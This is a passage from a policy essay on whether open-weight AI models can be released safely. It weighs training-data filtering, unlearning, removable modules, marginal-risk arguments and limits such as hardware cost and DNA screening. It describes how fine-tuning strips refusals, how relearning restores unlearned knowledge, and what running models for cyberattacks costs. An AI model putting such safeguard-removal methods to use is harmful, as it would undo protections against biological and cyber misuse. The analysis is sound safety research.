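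The claim about biology was weaker from the start. The modified model matched or exceeded experts on some written tests, and OpenAI's case depended on the model being no more capable than o3. It remained poor at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task a novice would need help with. But the study measured answers to questions, and nobody in it tried to do laboratory work with the model's help.

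The broad claim that Kimi K3 cannot carry out a cyberattack by itself is no longer credible. A narrower claim might still be true, such as that it cannot take full control of an up-to-date browser. Its ExploitBench results suggest this, but the testers would have to fine-tune the model and give it better scaffolds before its developer could rely on the results.

The official tests of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro covered only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. gpt-oss is the only model in the table with published biology scores from a version that someone had tried to make dangerous.

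## Can a model be made unable to do harm before release?

Once a model's weights are public, any protection has to be in the weights and survive further training by users. Refusals do not survive such training. A more ambitious approach is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose two models get the same question about growing a dangerous virus, and neither gives a useful answer. One learned the answer from scientific papers and was later trained to decline such questions, while the other never saw the papers. A test that counts harmful answers gives both models the same score.

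If a model has harmful information but is trained to refuse, a user only has to remove the refusals. If the model lacks the information, the user has to find it and teach it to the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* likewise notes that refusal training and classifiers leave a model's stored knowledge unchanged. A developer can therefore claim that a model is unable to do harm only if it lacks the necessary knowledge and users cannot easily put that knowledge back.

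Testers cannot always tell from a model's answers whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Some training methods make a model answer as if it were guessing, even though most of the knowledge is still in the weights. Researchers therefore train a protected model on the removed subject and measure how much training it needs to recover the knowledge. This is better evidence, since a model that relearns a whole subject from a handful of examples must have kept most of it.

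### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant is to remove the unwanted text before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with text related to biological threats. Their full filter has three steps:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searches the training data for these terms and flags every document that contains at least two of them. More than 90% of documents pass without further checks.
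3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged ones and decides which to remove.

The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

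O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

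Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the subjects that had been filtered out. The filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. It also held up under further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid one of the other protections. This matters because many people fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons and could restore a dangerous ability by accident.

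The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can train a model for 100 steps can probably afford thousands more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous text may be harder to assemble. If they are right, a budget-bounded inability claim depends mostly on the cost of data, which would fall sharply for everyone if one person shared a good collection.

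The models were also weak for their size, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their attacks give only a lower bound on what somebody could recover.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still read text it is given. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. A model saw only the question in the "closed-book" version, but also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version, much as it would if a search tool had found the paper.

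The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Their weights were the same in both versions, so the filter had removed knowledge from the weights without making the models unable to use it when someone supplied it. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can add affordances such as a search tool. A claim that a filtered model is unable to do harm therefore has to hold even when the model has a search tool and a library of relevant papers.

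The test may exaggerate how much an attacker gains. The team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could answer them by finding the right sentence. Planning an experiment or working out why one failed requires combining many facts, and a model with no background in the subject might do that badly even with access to the papers. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model may offer limited extra help. But a model can read hundreds of papers much faster than a person, which could be a large part of its value to an attacker.

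One partial remedy, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of ordinary text unchanged. Filtered models that also had this training resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. However, none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

### Why less biology data made little difference to gpt-oss

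OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They first removed o4-mini's refusals so that these would not distort the comparison. The two models performed about equally well in biology, and they concluded that the reduction "did not have a substantial effect".

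The apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance* arises because the two studies tested different things. If 1,000 documents in a dataset explain a laboratory technique, halving the dataset leaves about 500 of them, and a large model may need only a few. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove all the relevant documents and accepted the loss of many harmless ones.

A model can learn from small amounts of text that filtering leaves behind. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents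 gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for much larger models, but the trend may not continue to the frontier.

The studies also differ in how well they isolate the effect of the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with the same design on nearly the same amount of text. gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways, so some other advantage of gpt-oss could have hidden a modest effect of removing data. OpenAI's biology tests also required long answers and troubleshooting, which a strong model can partly reason out, while WMDP-Bio mostly tests recall.

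Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how it is done, and that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often do not report how much data they removed. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this part of their work. So a developer's statement that it filtered the training data is weak evidence that the model lacks harmful knowledge, unless the developer also publishes test results.

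OpenAI's team suggests a more reassuring interpretation of its result. If removing the data made little difference, attackers may not gain much by putting it back. Even if this is right, it is reassuring only about the removed documents, because the model has already learned much of the subject from the rest.

### Unlearning and resistance to tampering

Filtering has to happen before training, and a mistake may mean training the model again from scratch. Unlearning takes less computation because it tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, training pushes the model's internal signals towards a random direction, which turns them into noise. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to what they were before. The model then does badly on the hazardous subject and nearly as well as before on others.

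Hazardous knowledge is hard to remove because the same weights also store ordinary knowledge. Unlearning often blocks access to a fact without erasing it, and later training can restore that access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have reversed such protections with very little further training. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much training text to restore a token-filtered model to full ability as to restore one unlearned with RMU. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* could explain part of this gap, and the two studies also measured recovery differently.

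Tamper-resistant training tries to make the removal last by including attacks in the training process. In outline, the developer looks for weights W that minimise

G(W) + λ · E[h(a(W))],

where G(W) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, a is a simulated attack that changes the weights, h is the dangerous ability of the changed model, and λ sets how much the developer cares about that ability. E is the average over all the attacks the developer simulates. A real attacker can choose an attack that is not in that average, or can simply train for longer. The simulation is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method of this kind out of their comparison because it was costly and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged other abilities.

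Claims of success in this field are hard to compare because each study chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation and offers a common set of tests, applied to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a stronger method but warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety, because its own tests do not cover every way of recovering the unlearned knowledge.

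An international group of researchers met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities. In the resulting report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They list reliable unlearning among the methods researchers still need to develop.

### Removable modules

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants to serve them would have to train a second model on the full data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a method called GRAM for getting both models from one training run.

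GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The shared weights always learn from ordinary text, but they learn from virology papers only part of the time. The virology module learns from those papers every time, so knowledge of virology collects there, and the developer can delete the module after training. With four modules, the developer can choose which to keep and get 16 different versions of the model from one training run.

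The team tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. In models with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as one trained normally on all the data. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

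GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The GRAM model predicted text on the removed subject as well as a model given 60% of the normal training, compared with 85% for filtering. A lower figure means the model retained less of the subject. GRAM probably did better because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs much of the unlabelled virology. Unlabelled documents are a serious problem for filtering because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

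The evidence on whether an attacker could deliberately restore the ability is more limited. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each subject, roughly 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. They also measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out tasks. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its Claude products.

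GRAM has to be part of the original training, so it cannot be applied to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that can. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. It adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the eight whose use rises most when the model reads hazardous rather than ordinary text. Further training directs hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

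The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, with RMU alone for comparison. Lower scores mean less hazardous knowledge, and guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
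| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX kept about 80% of its reduction on Qwen3.5, compared with about 13% for RMU. On Intern-S2 it kept only 53%.

But the comparison does not simulate an attack on a published model. Jin and colleagues did the further training with the new experts still attached and removed them afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge from that training could be stored in the experts and removed with them. Someone who downloads the finished model has no such experts, so whatever they teach it stays in the weights. The training text was also ordinary instruction data, from which the team had excluded the life sciences. The results show that a developer can improve its model after isolating the hazardous knowledge and still remove most of that knowledge before release. They do not show how long it would take someone to restore that knowledge to the published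 model.

A developer that uses REX also has to protect the removed experts from theft. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. If a thief published the experts, people could restore the knowledge to copies they already had without retraining. Deleting them avoids this risk, but the developer can then no longer offer the full model to trusted researchers.

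### Specialised knowledge and shared skills

These methods work best when a dangerous ability depends on facts that appear in a small share of documents and that most users never need. Much of the biology in WMDP-Bio fits this description, but removing it still lowers performance in related subjects. REX lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

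Filtering is much less effective against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it, and they suggest that a model does not need precise knowledge to be abusive. Casper and colleagues report good results from filtering whole fields of science but poor ones from filtering narrow topics within a field. But developers would prefer to remove only the few dangerous topics and keep the rest of biology.

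The ability to find software flaws is harder to keep out of a model. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, think of inputs its programmers did not expect, and keep testing ideas until one works. A programmer fixing the same flaw does nearly all of this too. In April 2026, Anthropic considered the hacking ability of its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, yet *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had not trained it on security tasks. The ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* likewise attributes it to general improvements. A developer could therefore filter every hacking manual out of the training data and still produce a model with this ability.

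Tests of knowledge can miss this problem. REX cut Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity, from 57.6% to 28.2%, which is close to guessing, and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than two points. But a model that cannot name an attack technique may still find a flaw by reading the code, and WMDP-Cyber would not detect that ability. On Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity knowledge also reduced the score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Further training reversed most of that loss, but the drop suggests that the removal had affected more than cybersecurity.

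If a developer managed to remove the skill itself, the people who repair software would lose it too. Biology may be different. In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If so, removing dangerous biological knowledge from open models would hinder attackers more than defenders, and a developer could still give vetted researchers a hosted version that has it.

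ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, during training. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model would have to rely on the reduction alone.

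## Does it matter that similar models are already public?

Even if a developer can't keep a dangerous skill out of a model and expects users to train away its refusals, it can still defend publishing the weights by arguing that people can already download a similarly capable model, so the release will add little to the existing risk. This argument doesn't require the model to be harmless, and it doesn't lapse on release because it doesn't rely on withholding anything from users. If this is ever a good enough reason to publish, the strong form of the thesis, that only inability arguments survive publication, is false.

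### Marginal risk

Researchers call the added risk marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If 20 serious attacks of some kind are likely over the next three years without the release and 21 are likely with it, the marginal risk is one attack. This is true even if the attackers use the new model in all 21, because 20 of those attacks would have happened anyway by other means.

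Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
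5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two harms and got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open one. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone could now fine-tune an open image model on one person and share that model with users who had no skill.

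The answer about software depended on an assumption stated by Kapoor and colleagues, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox in 2026, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs a date, and a developer should not reuse an old assessment.

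In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, but they added that most research did not measure it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes much the same criticism almost two years later.

Two developers have publicly relied on this argument. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of OpenAI's gpt-oss was small. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier models because the company could do little after publishing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab reached a similar conclusion about Inkling, but said that finding a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient".

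### Measuring the baseline

The baseline is the risk without the release, and a developer can easily get it wrong. In an invented example, a model that is already public succeeds at 28% of a set of dangerous tasks as released, and at 45% with fine-tuning and good tools. A new model succeeds at 30% and 50% under the same two conditions.

| New model | Existing model | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
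| As released, 30% | As released, 28% | 2 points |
| Worst case, 50% | As released, 28% | 22 points |
| As released, 30% | Worst case, 45% | −15 points |
| Worst case, 50% | Worst case, 45% | 5 points |

Only the last row compares what a determined attacker could do with each model. A developer who used the third row would conclude that the new model is safer than the old one.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models resembled the second row, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This probably led them to overstate how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little. But they didn't find out how dangerous the other models could become if fine-tuned, which the next developer would need to know.

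Overestimating the models that are already public is a more worrying mistake. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public tests. If so, a rival model's advertised scores may overstate its ability, and a developer that used them as its baseline would underestimate how much its own model adds. The developer also has a reason not to check those scores, because a smaller addition makes release easier to justify.

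Two models with the same worst-case score can pose different risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related argument, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are already weaker. It finds that the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. These conditions matter for open releases too, because a well-known company's model, with good instructions and modest hardware requirements, may reach people who would never have found or managed to run the older public model.

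The argument doesn't fit accidents well. If a chatbot sometimes encourages vulnerable people to hurt themselves, the harm grows with the number of people who use such chatbots, however many similar ones exist. Williams and colleagues make the same point about loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing a second with the same chance roughly doubles the total risk.

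### Small steps add up

Suppose the best open model succeeds at 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 3 percentage points better than the last. Each developer can say that its own release made little difference, but together they have raised the best open model's success rate to 60%.

The tests may not even detect the steps. If two models each get 100 independent attempts and succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 14 percentage points. For a 3-point difference to be statistically significant, each model would need more than 2,000 attempts. A finding of "no significant increase" may therefore mean only that the test was too small.

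Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to OpenAI's High or Critical levels without any clear jump, so they advise developers to consider total, or absolute, risk as well as marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues say that a company or regulator must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the one before "a slippery slope".

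The result depends on which rule the ten developers follow:

- If each model may be up to 5 points better than the best one already public, all ten pass.
- If each may be up to 10 points better than the model that was public at the start, the first three pass and the fourth, at 42%, fails.
- If each must stay below an absolute limit of 50%, the first six pass and the seventh, at 51%, fails.

The second rule uses a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one such baseline, "pre-AI", such as the technology of 2023, and contrasts it with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models now available. The paper reports that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies. The early studies of chatbots and biological weapons used a pre-AI baseline. People with a 2023 chatbot found relevant information at about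 the same rate as people with only the internet, so those chatbots added little.

A fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase, but not how much one release would add. If open models have already reached 48%, a developer that withholds a 51% model leaves attackers with 48%, not the fixed baseline of 30%. A moving baseline, which includes the models already public, is right for predicting the effect of a single decision. It is a poor basis for a policy that every developer will follow, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls OpenAI's comparison "a moving target" and points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

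An absolute limit stops the accumulation, but it leaves little use for the marginal-risk argument. A developer whose model is below the limit can use its test results to make an inability argument, and one whose model is above it may not publish, however small the added risk. Marginal risk affects the decision only if someone is willing to allow a dangerous model because an equally dangerous one is already public.

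### The first model to reach a new level

The first developer to publish an open-weight model with a dangerous ability cannot argue that open models already have it. Moonshot was in this position with Kimi K3 in July 2026. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but GLM-5.2 had never completed the simulated attack on a company that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. Later developers can cite Kimi K3 as their baseline.

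In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities.

These firsts will keep happening as long as open models trail hosted ones and keep advancing. Estimates of the gap vary with the test:

| Source | What it measured | Gap |
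|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability, with GLM-5.3 the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

The figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found a narrower cyber gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly. Epoch AI's May figure also uses a lenient standard, counting an open model as caught up once the older hosted model is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the gap would be six months. The real gap may be larger still, because leading companies do not release all their best models.

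Even a six-month gap is short. A developer that wants to publish the first open model at a given capability level could wait half a year, and somebody else would probably have published one by then. The developer could also point to hosted models that reached that level months earlier.

### Can a hosted model serve as the baseline?

Whether GLM-5.2 added anything depends on which models it is compared with. It was probably an advance over other open models. But CAISI found it significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models, so it added nothing to what those models could already do.

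OpenAI used a hosted model in this way when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as a stand-in for what attackers could get from o3 by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Whether this is fair depends on how well the safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues say that anyone comparing an open release with a hosted one should examine the host's defences rather than assume they work.

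Suppose attackers would cause 0.1 incidents a day if nothing stopped them, or about 110 in three years. Suppose also that they would all use an open model if there were one, and that their only alternative is an equally capable hosted model.

| Hosted model | Incidents without the open release | Incidents the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 90%; stays online | 11 | 99 |
| Safeguards stop 20%; stays online | 88 | 22 |
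| Safeguards stop 20%; provider withdraws it after a year | 29 | 80 |

The capabilities are equal in every row, so a comparison of test scores would show no increase. The last row shows that even a badly protected hosted model is a weak baseline, because its provider may withdraw it.

A publicly available model can be withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended it three days after release. If another company had published an equally capable open model on the second day, on the grounds that Fable 5 was available anyway, its baseline would have disappeared the next day. An open-weight model is a much firmer baseline because nobody can recall it.

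Treating hosted models as the baseline would also remove the delay between abilities appearing in hosted models and becoming available without safeguards. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

### When an equally dangerous model is already public

The marginal-risk argument is strongest for a model that is no better than an existing open one at anything dangerous. Its defenders say that withholding such a model gives up benefits and prevents no harm, since attackers can use the existing one. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits that would be lost, including more competition, closer scrutiny by outsiders and the ability to process confidential data without sending it to another company. They admit that their framework does not account for what is lost by *not* releasing a model. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* adds that open models help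 people outside AI companies do safety research that requires access to the weights, and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

Critics object to the principle. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to the excuse that "everyone else is doing it", and argues that developers should coordinate to avoid building any AI that poses unacceptable risks. Williams and colleagues give the legal analogy of a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have caused it. Each company could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

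The analogy is a good reply to developers who are each about to release a model that goes slightly beyond what is already public, because together they could still prevent the harm, just as the mining companies could all have protected the worker. It is weaker against a developer that only matches existing public models, because no agreement among AI developers will delete the copies of Kimi K3.

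The strong form of the thesis therefore fails for these followers. A developer whose model can do serious harm may still have a sound argument for publishing it if a worst-case comparison shows that an existing open model is at least as dangerous and the new one is no easier to obtain or use. But few developers spend heavily on a model just to match an old one, and each improvement they make weakens the argument.

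## What limits on misuse remain after release?

A developer can also defend a release by pointing to obstacles to misuse that it never controlled and that publishing the weights does not remove. Someone who wants to start an epidemic still needs a laboratory, and someone who wants to break into a bank's network still needs a flaw that the bank has not fixed. Such obstacles help determine what belongs in F, the set of everything a user could feasibly add to the model.

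A developer who relies on one of these limits has to forecast how long it will last, because other people control it and the weights will still be available if it weakens.

| Limit | Who controls it | Can they tighten it after release? | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Partly, since chips already sold stay in use | Cheaper chips and smaller models |
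| Laboratory materials and skills | Suppliers and laboratories | Materials yes, skills hardly | Substitutes, and models that coach beginners |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA, and their regulators | Yes | Sellers that do not screen |
| Repaired software | Software makers and everyone who installs updates | Yes | Slow updates and faster attackers |
| Law enforcement | Police, courts and legislatures | Yes, for future acts | Attackers whom police cannot identify or reach |

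### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Very large models are hard to run, and Kimi K3 is among the largest that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The published weights use a format called MXFP4, which stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes

According to the cloud company Hyperstack, the format also stores a scaling number for each block of parameters. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for other models, the weights would take 5.6 terabytes.

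Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only 16 of its 896 experts. According to Lambda, another cloud company, about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of calculation but very little memory, because the next token may go to different experts. Lambda therefore spreads a single copy of the model over 16 processors. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports doing the same with 16 Nvidia H200 processors, which have 2,256 gigabytes of memory in total.

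An attacker can pay a company to run the model instead of owning this hardware. On 5 October 2026, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 such offers from 21 companies. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the lowest output price from any company was $9. Moonshot charged $0.30 per million for input tokens the model had already processed, which makes agents cheaper to run because they reprocess the same material many times.

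AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated company network. At these prices, an attempt with Kimi K3 that used all 100 million would cost about $58, assuming 99 million input tokens, 95% of them repeated, and 1 million output tokens. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, which would cost about $580 in total.

Using a hosted model is cheap, but the provider can inspect the attacker's requests and close their account. However, the attacker can choose among 21 companies, one of which promises to retain no data. Renting processors and loading the weights onto them gives more privacy, because the cloud company knows who its customer is but need not see any requests. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, 16 processors cost about $1,500 a day.

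Buying the hardware gives the most privacy but costs far more. Users in a Hugging Face discussion estimated that 22 new Nvidia H100 processors would cost $550,000 to $660,000. One thought that 16 small Nvidia DGX Spark computers could run Kimi K3 for about $100,000, but had not yet got it working on them. The hardware limit therefore mostly affects people who need complete privacy and have little money.

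### Why the hardware limit wears away

Running the Kimi K3 file will take the same amount of memory unless someone compresses it, so the cost of running it privately depends on hardware prices. Gomes cites an estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, a $600,000 cluster would cost about $100,000 after five years and $17,000 after ten.

The cost of getting the same ability from another model falls much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms alone accounting for a factor of about three. If prices for cyberattack ability fell at the same overall rate, the $58 attempt would cost between $6 and $12 a year later. Even with a much slower decline, the cost of an attempt would soon be negligible.

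Smaller models also make such abilities available on ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at four bits each its weights take up about 160 gigabytes, a ninth of what Kimi K3 needs. Two DGX Spark computers have enough memory for that and would cost roughly $12,500 at the per-machine price of the $100,000 cluster. In the personal blog post *a year to fix security*, jyn describes cheap models "capable of dangerous hacking" as now available to anyone. Without a test of the Flash model against Kimi K3, nobody can say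 how much less capable the smaller model is. Still, a developer who argues that its model is safe because few people can run it should expect that argument to last a year or two at most.

Governments could try to strengthen the limit by controlling chips. Gomes proposes chips that record or restrict what they run, but acknowledges that older hardware would remain a problem. Smuggling also weakens controls on sales. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

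### Laboratories and DNA orders

A biological attack requires physical work. The attacker has to obtain or make the organism, keep it alive, grow enough of it and spread it. A beginner with perfect written instructions can still fail at any of these stages. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss involved no laboratory work, so the size of this obstacle remains uncertain.

Suppliers can tighten control of dangerous materials after a model's release, for instance by checking customers or refusing to sell to individuals. But nobody can take laboratory skills away from people who have them, and a better model may help others acquire them by explaining why an experiment failed. Kimi K3 can also interpret images, so a user could show it a photograph of the result. Models may therefore reduce the difficulty of laboratory work, which some of their developers cite as a limit on misuse.

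Screening of DNA orders is less vulnerable to tampering than safeguards built into an open-weight model. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The check takes place at the company, so an attacker can't remove it by altering a downloaded model. Companies can also update their lists when researchers discover a new danger, even if the attacker's model is years old.

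Screening protects only as well as the weakest seller, however. Suppose 20 companies sell DNA, 19 of them catch 95% of dangerous orders, and one doesn't screen. On average they catch about 90%, but an attacker who finds the company that doesn't screen will get every order through. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so their staff may not need to place an order. And a capable model might help an attacker disguise an order, which would force screeners to keep improving their methods.

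How well these limits work depends on what the attack requires. A few suppliers can block an attack that needs rare materials, but controlling materials will do little if the attack needs only common ones, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei fears.

### Repaired software

Repairing a software flaw stops attacks that depend on it, but only against people who have installed the repair. This holds whichever model the attacker uses and however they have altered the model. Software makers can keep finding and repairing flaws for years after a model is released, so this limit can get stronger with time.

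The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes the browser's source code, so changes are public before users get the finished version.

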